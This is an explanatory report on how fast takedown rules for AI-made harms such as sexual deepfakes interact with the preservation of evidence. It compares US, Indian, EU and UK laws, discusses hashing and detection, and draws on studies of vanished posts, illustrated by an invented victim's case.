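# Fast Takedowns and the Preservation of Evidence of AI-Enabled Harms

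## What counts as evidence of an AI-enabled harm, and how does removal destroy it?

An AI-enabled harm is an injury that someone inflicts using an AI system, or that the system causes by itself. The best-known kind is sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos that show a real person nude or in a sexual act. Others include cloned voices used in fraud and forged messages submitted as evidence in court. Such material can spread within hours, so laws and platform rules increasingly set short deadlines for taking it offline. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, gives covered platforms 48 hours from a valid request. Fast removal protects the person shown, but victims, police, regulators and researchers also need to find out who made the material, with what tool, and how far it spread, and they usually start investigating after it has been removed.

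In an invented case, a colleague sends Dana, a dental nurse, a link on Monday morning to a post on a large social platform. Somebody has used an AI image tool to turn a holiday photograph of her into a nude picture and posted it from an account without a real name. Dana takes a screenshot and reports the post as non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images, real or AI-made, shared without the consent of the person shown). On Tuesday night the poster closes the account. By Wednesday noon the link leads to an error page, as Dana wanted.

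A month later she has a lawyer and a suspect, a former boyfriend called Mark, who had the holiday photograph. Her screenshot shows the picture and the account's handle, but not the web address or how many people saw the post. Mark's lawyer can point out that anyone can fake a screenshot. The police can ask the platform who ran the account, but the login records may have expired. The platform can confirm that it received a report and acted under its nudity rule. The company behind the image tool might still hold the prompt and the photograph, but nobody knows which company that is. A researcher counting deepfakes on the platform will miss this one because the post is gone. If Mark is innocent, he also needs the records that would identify the real poster, because they would clear him.

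### Five layers of evidence

What Dana's case lacks is several different things, which different parties hold and which disappear at different speeds.

The item itself is the image, video, audio or text. The platform stores a copy, the poster probably has one, and so does any viewer who saved it. A takedown ends public access to the post but does not delete the private copies.

Metadata is the information attached to an item: the upload time, the account, the network address the poster logged in from, and any information in the file about its origin. The platform holds most of it, and some of it expires whether or not anyone takes the post down. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* warn that the company may store login addresses "for a very brief period of time". A police officer who acts a month later can therefore be too late, even if the platform keeps every picture it removes.

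The record of spread covers views, shares, comments and copies. Part of it is public while the post is live, and a takedown removes that part at once. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited labels on live posts from four large platforms and found that deepfakes on politically sensitive subjects had a median of 160,000 views. The platform may keep its own view logs after a takedown, but it cannot see copies on other services, so nobody has the complete record.

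The generation record is the prompt, input image, output, model version, settings, account and time behind a piece of AI-made content. The AI developer normally holds it, but no company has a record when someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer. A social platform's takedown does not delete the developer's record, but it doesn't stop the logs from expiring either, since the developer may never learn that the image drew a complaint.

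The last layer, and the only one that a takedown creates, is the platform's record of who reported the post, when, under which rule, and what the platform did. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services to send affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Platforms also file these statements in a public database, but it is a poor substitute for the content. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, only Instagram supplied data that allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media. Such content accounted for 9.31% of Instagram's statements from January 2025 to September 2026, and Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of it. Those figures don't show what the items contained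 or whether the decisions were right.

### Takedown, deletion and sealed hold

People use "removal" to mean either takedown or deletion. A takedown makes content unavailable to the public on a service, whether or not the service keeps a copy. Deletion erases the stored copy so that nobody can recover it. A company that takes content down can keep it in a sealed hold, under restricted access and for a fixed time.

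Under British law, content can be taken down without being deleted. The *Online Safety Act 2023* defines "taking down" to include permanently hiding content so that users cannot encounter it, which a company can do while keeping the file. When a user deletes a post, it vanishes from view, but Facebook (2019) told users that the data could take up to 90 days to leave its systems. Meta's terms, as ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes them, allow longer where immediate deletion would hamper an investigation of illegal activity or compliance with a legal duty to preserve evidence.

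Something close to a sealed hold also exists. If the police make a proper request, X will "preserve, but not disclose" a snapshot of an account's records for 90 days while the police obtain the legal papers needed to see it. These requests, and the preservation orders that compel a company to keep specified data, separate the duty to keep data from the duty to hand it over.

The weakness of preservation requests is that someone has to make them in time. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* says that the company keeps no data for police purposes unless a valid preservation request arrives before the user has deleted the content. That statement doesn't cover content that Meta itself removes. In Dana's case, the poster closed the account on Tuesday night, which left the police at most two working days to open a file and write to the platform. Larger investigations have had the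 same problem. Fortune (2017) reported that Twitter had deleted tweets and other data from accounts linked to Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election, and that officials thought the information was probably lost forever.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, a 2025 study, found that prompt removal markedly reduces the spread of illegal content, and that the benefit becomes negligible once the delay passes a couple of weeks. The need to preserve evidence therefore does not justify leaving a picture in public view while lawyers prepare. The evidence is lost when the picture is deleted, or when no one with a reason to examine the surviving copy can access it.

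### Who needs which layer

| Who | Layers they need most | What they use them for |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in civil cases | Item, metadata, spread | To show what somebody published, who did it and how much damage followed |
| Police and prosecutors | Item, metadata, generation record | To identify a suspect and prove the act |
| Regulators | Decision record, generation record, spread | To judge whether a company's systems met its legal duties |
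| Auditors | Item together with decision record | To re-judge a sample of decisions and count the errors |
| Researchers measuring prevalence | Item and spread, for removed and surviving content alike | To estimate how common a harm is |
| Incident databases (public collections of reports of AI harms) | Item or a reliable description, metadata | To confirm that an event happened and avoid counting it twice |
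| People wrongly accused | Original item, metadata, generation record | To show that a recording is genuine, or that someone else made the fake |
| People wrongly moderated | Item, decision record | To contest the removal |

Advisers tell victims, who have the strongest wish to see an image gone, to collect the proof. Without My Consent's *Evidence Preservation* tells them to save everything before deleting anything "or ask anyone else to". Tech Safety gives the same advice in a worked example about a woman whose first instinct is to report a video to the website that hosts it. RAINN (2025), the American anti-sexual-violence organisation, lists screenshots, links, account names, dates, threats and any earlier reports as things to save. But The Cyber Helpline's *How to preserve digital evidence and report cybercrime* tells victims that they need not save explicit images, only evidence of the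 offender's behaviour, and the Australian regulator eSafety warns against saving any sexual images of people under 18. A victim who follows either rule depends on the platform to preserve the image itself.

Collecting evidence well is also difficult. Courts typically want proof of authenticity and a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it. Dana's phone screenshot falls well short of that standard. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) guide to investigations that use online material, says that material collected unsoundly is too unreliable to establish facts.

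Police can get much more, but they need legal paperwork. Meta explains that under US law, police can use a subpoena to get basic subscriber records such as a name, an email address and recent login addresses. They need a court order to also get message headers and similar records, and a search warrant to get the photographs and messages themselves. Each step takes time, and Meta's 90-day preservation period runs in the meantime.

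A regulator is usually less interested in one picture than in why a system produced or spread thousands of them, so it wants the company's internal records preserved early. In January 2026 the European Commission told X to keep all internal documents and data on its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. In GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, a spokesman said "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them". The Commission opened its formal investigation of Grok on 26 January, more than two weeks after the order, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

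Accused people get too little attention in this debate. Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Raffaela Spone over a supposed deepfake of one of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, then dropped the charges because, according to Inside Edition's *Cheerleader Says Damage Already Done*, they were "unable to confirm the video was falsified". Gizmodo reported that the video was real. A court convicted Spone of harassment over anonymous text messages, and she was appealing. For an article reposted by Nemann Law Offices, The Washington Post showed the broadcast version of the video to three forensic experts. They thought a deepfake "highly unlikely" but could not reach a firm conclusion because the video quality was poor and they lacked other evidence. An original file might have settled the matter before anyone brought a charge.

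A user who disputes a mistaken removal starts from the platform's record of the decision. The German civil-rights group GFF, in a complaint about YouTube, argues that users who never learn why a post broke the rules can do little to dispute the decision. Article 20 of the DSA, also in Prighter's text, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, and gives the same right to people who reported content and disagree with the outcome. A platform that erased removed posts after 90 days would have no post to re-examine when a complaint arrived in the second half of that period.

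### What a hash can and cannot prove

If a platform deletes a picture and keeps only its hash, a short code computed from the file, it preserves part of the evidence. There are two kinds of hash, with different uses.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a hash that begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, the hash begins ef537f25. If the platform logged the SHA-256 hash of Dana's picture on Monday, and a file on Mark's laptop has the same hash in October, the two files are for practical purposes certain to be identical. The match does not prove that Mark made the picture, or that the picture is fake. Dana's screenshot will never match, because it is a different file that shows the same thing.

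A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes. A toy version shrinks the picture to eight grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Squares with brightness 200, 180, 40, 30, 190, 60, 50 and 170 have an average of 115 and give 11001001. If someone lightens and recompresses the picture, the values might become 208, 191, 52, 38, 202, 69, 61 and 179. The average rises to 125, but the code is still 11001001. Cropping shifts the picture under the grid, so the code might become 10010011, which differs in four places out of eight, about as many as the code for an unrelated picture would. Real systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are far more refined, but *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that hashes of this family tolerate colour changes and noise but fail on crops.

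So a perceptual hash can find probable re-uploads of Dana's picture, which a person then has to look at. Exact matching can miss many copies. For *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected versions of 162 viral pictures from the web. After they removed identical files using a cryptographic hash called MD5, 9,646 versions remained, and searching for the hash of any one of them would have missed all the others.

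Neither kind of hash lets a judge see what the picture showed. Researchers disagree about how much a perceptual hash reveals about the image. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports rebuilding approximate images from hashes, while *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) finds that perceptual hashes protect privacy sufficiently.

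### Why the original file matters more when AI made it

A photograph often carries details of the device and the time it was taken, and flaws in the sensor can tie it to one particular camera. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that AI-made images lack these identifying traces. Detecting that an image is synthetic still doesn't show who made it, when, or with which tool.

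Even telling whether an image is real or synthetic gets harder as it is copied. Guillaro and colleagues put 100 real photographs and 1,000 synthetic ones through up to five rounds of random cropping, resizing and compression to imitate reposting. Six detectors averaged 78.8% accuracy on first-round copies and 70.7% on a copy picked at random, where guessing would score 50%. On viral pictures from the web, they averaged 67.3% on the earliest copy the researchers could find and 63.4% on a random one. The best detector scored 97.3% on first-round copies but only 78.4% on random copies of the viral pictures. These were general images, so the exact figures may not carry over to sexual deepfakes. Accuracy probably still declines, because compression and resizing weaken the same faint traces whatever the picture shows. Copying also makes it harder to identify which system generated an image, according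 to *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026).

Developers have tried to help by marking their output. Content Credentials are a signed note in the file's metadata that can record which tool made the file and when, while a watermark is a signal hidden in the image itself. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to the four platforms, 15 of them with machine-readable marks, and downloaded what they could. Most of the original marks were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools look for had survived, which helps a victim if the offender used one of those companies' products. Developers of tools built for undressing people have little reason to mark their output at all.

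A surviving mark is also limited evidence in court. OpenAI advises anyone checking an image to use the original exported file, because screenshots, cropping and conversion can weaken the signals. A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but it doesn't identify the user or the prompt. An OpenAI tool may still have been used even if the check finds no signal.

Only the generation record connects the picture to an account, a time and the holiday photograph that somebody uploaded. If the developer kept the output or its cryptographic hash, and the platform kept the file as the poster uploaded it, an exact match between the two would be very strong evidence. But Dana's lawyer must first know which developer to ask, and the original file is the best clue. Once the platform has deleted that file, the generation record can expire before anyone learns that it concerns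 her.

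## How fast must platforms remove harmful AI content, and what must they keep?

The main argument for short deadlines is that a platform can hide a picture in minutes, but nobody can recall the copies that viewers have already saved. CFake, a website that published sexual deepfakes of famous women until US authorities seized its domain in June 2026, gives some idea of the audience for such content. French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, which drew 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). At an even rate, that is about 5,500 views an hour, or 267,000 in two days.

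Averaged across every item on the site, the same figure is only about 13 views a month each, so a few pictures presumably drew most of the audience. A small audience can still do serious damage. One woman pictured on the site told US investigators that the images had caused her psychological harm. For someone like Dana, who is not famous, the number of people who see the picture probably matters less than whether they know her. A colleague had already found it, and her patients or family could find it too.

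Removing content matters more in the early hours than later because each viewer may make more copies. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, to use a hypothetical rate, one copy would become about 1.2 on average after three hours and 16 after 48. Real sharing slows as people lose interest. This fits the 2025 audit of takedown delays, which found that removal after a couple of weeks achieves little.

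The laws differ sharply on whether the platform must then keep its own copy.

### The United States: 48 hours, and no duty to keep anything

US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires a platform to remove an image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

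These duties took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the Act became law. They apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry what users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

The Act does not require platforms to keep the removed image, its metadata or the poster's account records. It also gives the poster no procedure for contesting a removal. In other laws, such a procedure is a common reason for keeping a copy.

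The US Congress also did not define "remove", so a company has to work out whether it may keep the file in sealed storage. One argument that it may not rests on the law's wording. The clause that shields platforms from lawsuits covers both "disabling of access to, or removal of" material, while the 48-hour duty mentions only removal. Courts usually assume that lawmakers who use two different terms mean two different things, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains when discussing another part of the law. On that reading, hiding a picture would not count as removing it.

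The opposite reading, that a platform can remove an image without erasing it, seems stronger. The victim's request concerns an image "published on the covered platform", and a file in restricted storage is no longer published. Other federal laws, described below, require companies to preserve evidence when they report child sexual abuse material or when the police ask. If "remove" meant "erase", a company that received a police request and a victim's request for the same image could not comply with both. Courts generally try to read statutes so that they don't conflict. Still, a cautious platform lawyer could advise deletion, and the Act gives the company no reason to resist that advice.

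It is not entirely clear whether the 48-hour duty covers deepfakes. The Act's criminal provisions deal separately with authentic images and "digital forgeries", but the platform duty refers only to "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service sets out both possible readings and notes that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the platform duty, states in its guide for businesses that the law does cover images created or altered with AI.

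That guide is also the best indication of what platforms will record. It advises them to give each request an identifying number, so that the victim, the company and the police know they are discussing the same image. It also suggests hashing removed images to stop them from reappearing. The FTC chairman's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* encourages companies to share the hashes with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when the images show minors, and with StopNCII.org when they show adults. But the guide doesn't advise platforms about keeping the image itself. A platform that followed it closely could end up with only a request number and a hash for Dana's picture.

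The FTC began enforcement with letters its chairman sent in the days before the deadline, reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 20 May, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies appeared to have no process for victims' requests, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The FTC (2026) also runs a complaints website. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), published in September, directs victims there if a platform has neither removed the image nor replied after 48 hours.

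The FTC missed a chance to preserve evidence when it warned nudify companies. These companies may hold the full record of how an image was generated, including the photograph the customer uploaded. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) tells recipients to comply immediately, "cease and desist" from illegal conduct and contact the agency within 48 hours, but it does not tell them to preserve records. A nervous operator could respond by wiping its servers. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime in the United States, but prosecutors would have to prove that intent. In its dealings with X in January, the European Commission had ordered preservation first.

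### India: two or three hours, then 180 days

India gives platforms much shorter deadlines and a general duty to keep what they remove. Its Information Technology Rules of 2021 set conditions that online services must meet to avoid liability for what their users post. The Gazette of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) amended those rules, effective 20 February 2026.

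Press coverage concentrated on a new three-hour deadline, which replaced one of 36 hours. It starts when a platform receives an order from a court or the government, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). An individual victim would rely on a different rule with a shorter deadline. The limit for nudity, non-consensual intimate imagery and morphed pictures fell from 24 hours to two, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the amendments notified on 10th February 2026* from the electronics ministry, MeitY. This deadline starts when the person shown, or someone acting for them, complains.

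The retention duty is older than the new deadlines. Rule 3(1)(g) of the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (Indian Kanoon, 2021) requires a service that removes or disables access to material to preserve it and "associated records" for 180 days "without vitiating the evidence in any manner". The duty applies whether the service acted on an official order, on a user's complaint or on its own initiative, so it covers a deepfake that a platform takes down within two hours at a victim's request. The law firm JSA (2026) notes that a court or an authorised agency can require the company to keep the material longer.

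A neighbouring clause would help in a case like Dana's, where the poster closed the account, because it requires services to keep a user's registration information for 180 days after the user cancels the account. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that suspends someone for misusing AI-made content must also do so in a way that preserves evidence, according to SCC Online (2026). The amendments also require providers of AI tools to embed permanent metadata or an identifier in lawful synthetic content where technically feasible. None of this guarantees a useful record, because a poster can register with false details and the rule does not specify whether "associated records" include login addresses or view counts.

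The ministry proposed another change in March 2026. The draft in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) would keep the 180-day retention period and state explicitly that the rules do not displace longer retention duties in other laws.

India's rule requires companies to keep removed material for six months "for investigation purposes", but it gives neither the victim nor the poster a right to see it. People dispute many of the removals, and anyone who wanted to show that officials had misused a three-hour order would need the removed posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and another petitioner challenged the Sahyog Portal, a government system for sending takedown notices to platforms, in the Bombay High Court. They argued that it allows the blocking of content on "wholly vague grounds", according to The Wire's *Supreme Court Stays HC Proceedings Challenging Legality of Sahyog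 Portal*. The Supreme Court has since stayed the High Court cases.

### Europe: one hour for terrorist content, and "swiftly" for intimate images

The European Union's shortest deadline is for terrorist content. Under Regulation 2021/784, a hosting service has one hour after receiving a removal order from a national authority to remove the material or disable access to it across the EU. A company that has never had an order from that authority normally gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure first. A company that persistently misses the deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

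Article 6 of the same Regulation requires the company to keep the removed material and related data for six months. The authorities can extend this period while a challenge to the removal is under way. What the company keeps may be used only for proceedings in which someone contests the removal, for the company's own handling of complaints, and for preventing, investigating and prosecuting terrorist offences. The company must protect it with technical and organisational safeguards.

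This is close to a complete sealed hold. It is also the only fast-removal rule here that expressly keeps content for the benefit of the person who posted it. The rule covers terrorist content however it was made, so it would apply to an AI-made recruitment video for a terrorist group but not to a sexual deepfake.

British law has no comparable retention clause for intimate images. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to run systems designed to take down illegal content "swiftly" once they know about it, and they must treat sharing an intimate image without consent as a priority offence. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February 2026 the government said it would add a 48-hour removal limit for such images through its Crime and Policing Bill.

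A company may hide an image and keep a copy, but the takedown duty does not require it to. Companies do face some indirect pressure to keep copies, because users can complain if a service wrongly removes their post as illegal, and a company that has erased the file cannot easily review its decision or restore the post.

### Laws that deal only with keeping

Another group of laws sets no deadline for removal. The most protective applies to child sexual abuse material. US companies that learn of such material on their services must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the time they must preserve the report's contents from 90 days to one year. It also allows them to keep the material longer to combat child sexual exploitation. Companies must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that give context to the report, store everything securely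 and limit which employees can see it.

The company's own report triggers this duty automatically, so no police officer has to act in time. The duty can also apply to AI-made images, because the federal definition of child pornography includes sexually explicit pictures altered to show an identifiable minor. A platform that reports a sexually explicit deepfake of a 16-year-old must therefore keep the evidence for a year, but if the person shown is 26, it can delete everything as soon as it has dealt with her removal request.

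For adults, the main American tool for preserving evidence is a request under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act. Any governmental entity can send one without a judge's approval, and the provider must then preserve the records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days. A renewed request extends this by another 90 days. The request covers only material that exists when it arrives, so it cannot recover an image the company has already deleted. Victims, defence lawyers and researchers cannot make these requests.

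The European equivalent dates from 18 August 2026. Under the e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543), an authority in one EU country can now send a European Preservation Order directly to a service provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider must preserve the data for 60 days, and the authority can add 30 more. If the authority confirms within that time that it has issued a request for the data, the provider must keep them for as long as it takes to hand them over. A suspect or accused person can also ask for an order, through whatever defence rights national law provides. That could help Mark, the suspect in Dana's case, if he were innocent. The authorities would still decide whether to issue an order, and he would have to know he was under suspicion before the poster's login records expired.

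### Deadlines and retention periods side by side

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline for removal | How long the company must keep the material | Whom the retention serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | No duty | Nobody |
| India's IT Rules, intimate and morphed images | Complaint by or for the person shown | 2 hours | 180 days, or longer on official direction | Investigators |
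| India's IT Rules, other unlawful content | Court or government order | 3 hours | 180 days, or longer on official direction | Investigators |
| EU Regulation 2021/784, terrorist content | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | 6 months, or longer during a challenge | People contesting a removal; investigators |
| UK Online Safety Act, intimate images | Report or other knowledge | "Swiftly"; government announced 48 hours in February 2026 | No duty attached to the takedown | Nobody |
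| US REPORT Act, child sexual abuse material | Company's report to NCMEC | None | 1 year, or longer by choice | Police and child-protection bodies |
| US 2703(f) request | Request from a governmental entity | None | 90 days, renewable for another 90 | Police and prosecutors |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | European Preservation Order | None | 60 days, plus 30, then until production | Prosecutors and courts; the accused can ask for an order |

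The shortest removal deadlines come with a duty to keep the content, but the 48-hour deadline in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. One likely explanation is that a government ordering a removal often also wants to prosecute someone, so it has a reason to write retention into the law. Under the Act, the process starts with a request from a victim, who most urgently wants the image removed.

India's two-hour rule shows that a legislature can require both rapid removal and preservation of evidence in the same set of rules. The process also starts with a victim's complaint, and the platform must still keep a copy of the removed content for 180 days. This doesn't prove that Indian platforms comply or that anyone uses the copies.

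How long platforms must keep evidence matters less than what triggers the requirement. Dana found a lawyer and a suspect after about a month, so automatic retention for 180 days would leave her five months to involve the police. A 90-day preservation request would also last long enough for many investigations, but the shorter the takedown deadline, the less likely the police are to send one in time. Police are unlikely to open a file and write to a company within two hours of a complaint.

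None of the retention duties lists researchers among the people it serves. The closest provision in American law is an exception in the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions, which exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for a "legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose." Similar exceptions cover disclosures to the police and in legal proceedings. The new crimes therefore need not stop a platform from showing a removed deepfake of an adult to a scientist under proper controls, but the Act does not require the platform to do so or to keep a copy. In the EU, researchers have to rely on Article 40 of the DSA, which governs access to data and is separate from the retention duties.

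### What a short deadline does inside a platform

Platform teams have two days to handle a request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC's Take It Down Act Stakeholder Letter Signals a New Compliance Priority* (2026) lists their tasks as verifying the request, finding the content, identifying copies, coordinating internal teams and documenting the response. Verification can be the hardest because people may disagree about whether the person shown consented or later withdrew consent. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the Act gives little guidance on how far a platform should investigate or how confident it should be before it acts.

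The penalties push moderators to remove images when they are unsure. If a moderator thinks a request has a one-in-ten chance of being valid, leaving the image up carries an expected penalty of about $5,300, a tenth of $53,088, assuming the FTC pursues every breach. It won't, so the true figure is lower, but wrongly removing an image costs the company almost nothing. The Act protects a company that removes lawful material in good faith, provided that the facts made unlawful publication apparent, and it gives the poster no counter-notice process.

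An article by a law clerk at NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes the same incentive for platforms to remove material quickly without adequate checks. The article compares the Act with American copyright law, which lets a user answer a takedown with a counter-notice and penalises frivolous claims. Even under those rules, platforms often remove material without assessing each claim. The critics include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, so the worry is not confined to opponents of regulation. Supporters can reasonably reply that a platform can restore a wrongly removed picture if it still has it, whereas a victim cannot undo two more days of exposure.

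A short deadline does not directly cause platforms to delete files, because hiding a post and moving the file to restricted storage can be a single automated step. A platform with such a system can meet a two-hour limit as easily as a two-day one. But the company must pay to build the system, secure a store of extremely sensitive images, control who opens them and answer for any leak. In Europe, it must also deal with people's right to have their data erased. American law penalizes removing an adult's image late but not deleting it afterwards, so a small forum with one volunteer moderator will probably delete the image.

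The same incentives should lead platforms to keep good records of their decisions. A company facing an FTC inquiry needs to show when the request arrived, what it did and how soon, and the tracking number helps with that. The Act will therefore probably leave plenty of evidence about how platforms behaved but little about the images. An auditor could use the records to measure how often a company met the 48-hour limit, but would need the images to check whether those removals were right.

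### When prosecutors seize the site

Authorities can also take content out of public view by seizing a site's domain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations obtained federal warrants for CFake.com and a related site, SOCFake.com, and redirected both addresses to law enforcement notices. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to TechSpot. Italian cyber police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on 10 June and accused him of being an administrator of CFake.

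Seizing a domain gives the authorities control only of the address. The files remain on the server, and investigators need a separate search or a cooperative hosting company to get them. In this case investigators had evidently examined much of the material, because they could count the images, the people shown and the site's 200,000 user accounts. Nobody could have made that count if the operators had deleted everything after a complaint. The accounts might also lead police to the people who uploaded the pictures, and the images could allow police to notify some of the 14,000 people shown.

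Official counts differ even here. The Justice Department referred to thousands of "digital forgeries", while the US Attorney's Office for New Jersey described hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos. One possible reason is that the legal definition of a digital forgery covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Applying that test requires someone to look at the images.

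The Act also provides for government custody of evidence at the end of a successful prosecution. When a court sentences a person for publishing such images, it must order them to forfeit the material they distributed, along with the proceeds and any property used in the crime. By then the case is over, and a victim who wants the evidence for a civil claim has to go through the authorities.

Prosecutors can seize a site that exists to publish deepfakes, but they won't seize a large social platform because one anonymous user posted a picture of a dental nurse. In a case like hers, a copy survives only if the platform normally keeps one, the law requires it to, or the police send a written request in time.

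## How much evidence disappears, and which kinds?

Posts are hard to count after they disappear. Researchers have to record posts while they are live and check later which remain. Few have done this, partly because platforms have restricted the tools that once let outsiders collect posts in bulk.

*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) recorded posts through two test accounts, each posing as an adult man in Switzerland interested in politics. One scrolled through Instagram's recommendations from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election. The other used TikTok in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. The software running the accounts liked posts that a language model had flagged as relevant, so that the platforms would recommend more of them. It saved every post, political or not, as the platform delivered it. In more than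 200 hours of scrolling, the accounts recorded over 4,000 posts.

### What vanished from one TikTok feed

The researchers then went back to the TikTok posts on three dates.

| Date of check | Still online | Deleted | Otherwise unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2025 | 82.27% | 6.89% | 10.84% |
| 19 February 2025 | 81.51% | 7.53% | 10.97% |
| 4 March 2025 | 76.66% | 10.59% | 12.76% |

Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the posts had disappeared, depending on the date. The last column includes posts that users had archived and posts from accounts that had become private. The test account first recorded the posts between 8 January and 25 February, one to eight weeks before the final check.

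Many of the lost posts had been popular. Between 32.5% and 42.0% of them had passed 100,000 plays, and between 7.0% and 9.6% had passed a million.

Political posts disappeared much more often than others. On 4 March, 53.57% of them remained online, compared with 79.15% of other posts. Political posts made up about 9.7% of the feed when the account saw it, but only about 6.8% of what was left on 4 March. Anyone who began collecting that day would have underestimated their share of the feed by almost a third.

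That comparison rests on a few hundred political posts at most, and the language model searched for material about one party, the far-right AfD. It also dates from nine days after the vote, when supporters may have been deleting old campaign posts. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether TikTok had removed a post or the user had deleted it, so 23.3% is not a moderation rate. The cause also matters for preservation, because a rule like India's 180-day retention requirement applies when a service removes a post but may not apply when the user deletes it. The checks measured only public availability, so TikTok may still hold copies of some of the missing posts.

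A separate part of the study compared the two feeds with the platforms' official research tools, which give approved researchers access to public data. The tools returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the Instagram posts came from smaller accounts, so the Instagram figure shouldn't be read as evidence of removal. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.47% of the Instagram posts.

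### Posts that vanish before anyone records them

New videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in TikTok's research tool, and posts from new accounts can take up to four days to appear in Meta's. If a victim reports a deepfake from a new account the evening it is posted and the platform removes it the next morning, the post may never appear in the research tool. This will happen more often as platforms remove posts faster.

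*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) used records of about 2 million Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers from the weeks around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It found that 10,811 of the posts, about 0.5%, had disappeared. In the ordinary weeks before the attack, half of the posts that disappeared were last visible within 21 hours of publication.

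The software collected posts once a day. It missed any post that went up after one collection and came down before the next, so posts that Facebook removed quickly were the most likely to be missing from the records. The removed posts that the researchers could see had a median lifetime of less than a day, so the researchers probably missed many others. The records also contained no images or videos, so nobody could study what had been wrong with many of the posts.

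Goldstein and colleagues found indirect signs of who was responsible. On many different pages, removals slowed sharply about 30 hours after posting, which points more to a process at Facebook than to thousands of separate decisions by publishers. For comparison, the child-protection centre NCMEC voluntarily deletes its posts about missing children once the children are found. Those posts lasted 7.3 days on average, against 2.7 days for all removed posts. Facebook therefore probably removed most of the posts that disappeared, though this evidence can't show who removed any particular one.

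The removed posts differed systematically from those that stayed up. Publishers with a reputation for misinformation received 66.1% of the likes, shares and comments on removed posts but only 28.2% of those on posts that stayed up. About a third of the missing posts disappeared because an entire page came down, as happened on a small scale when the poster in Dana's case closed the account.

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording everything first. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) drew on another team's collection of all 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022, captured about ten minutes after each was posted. This let the researchers label a sample before knowing which tweets would stay online. Trained native speakers classified 540,000 tweets, with three people judging each one, and the researchers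 checked which were still online five months after posting.

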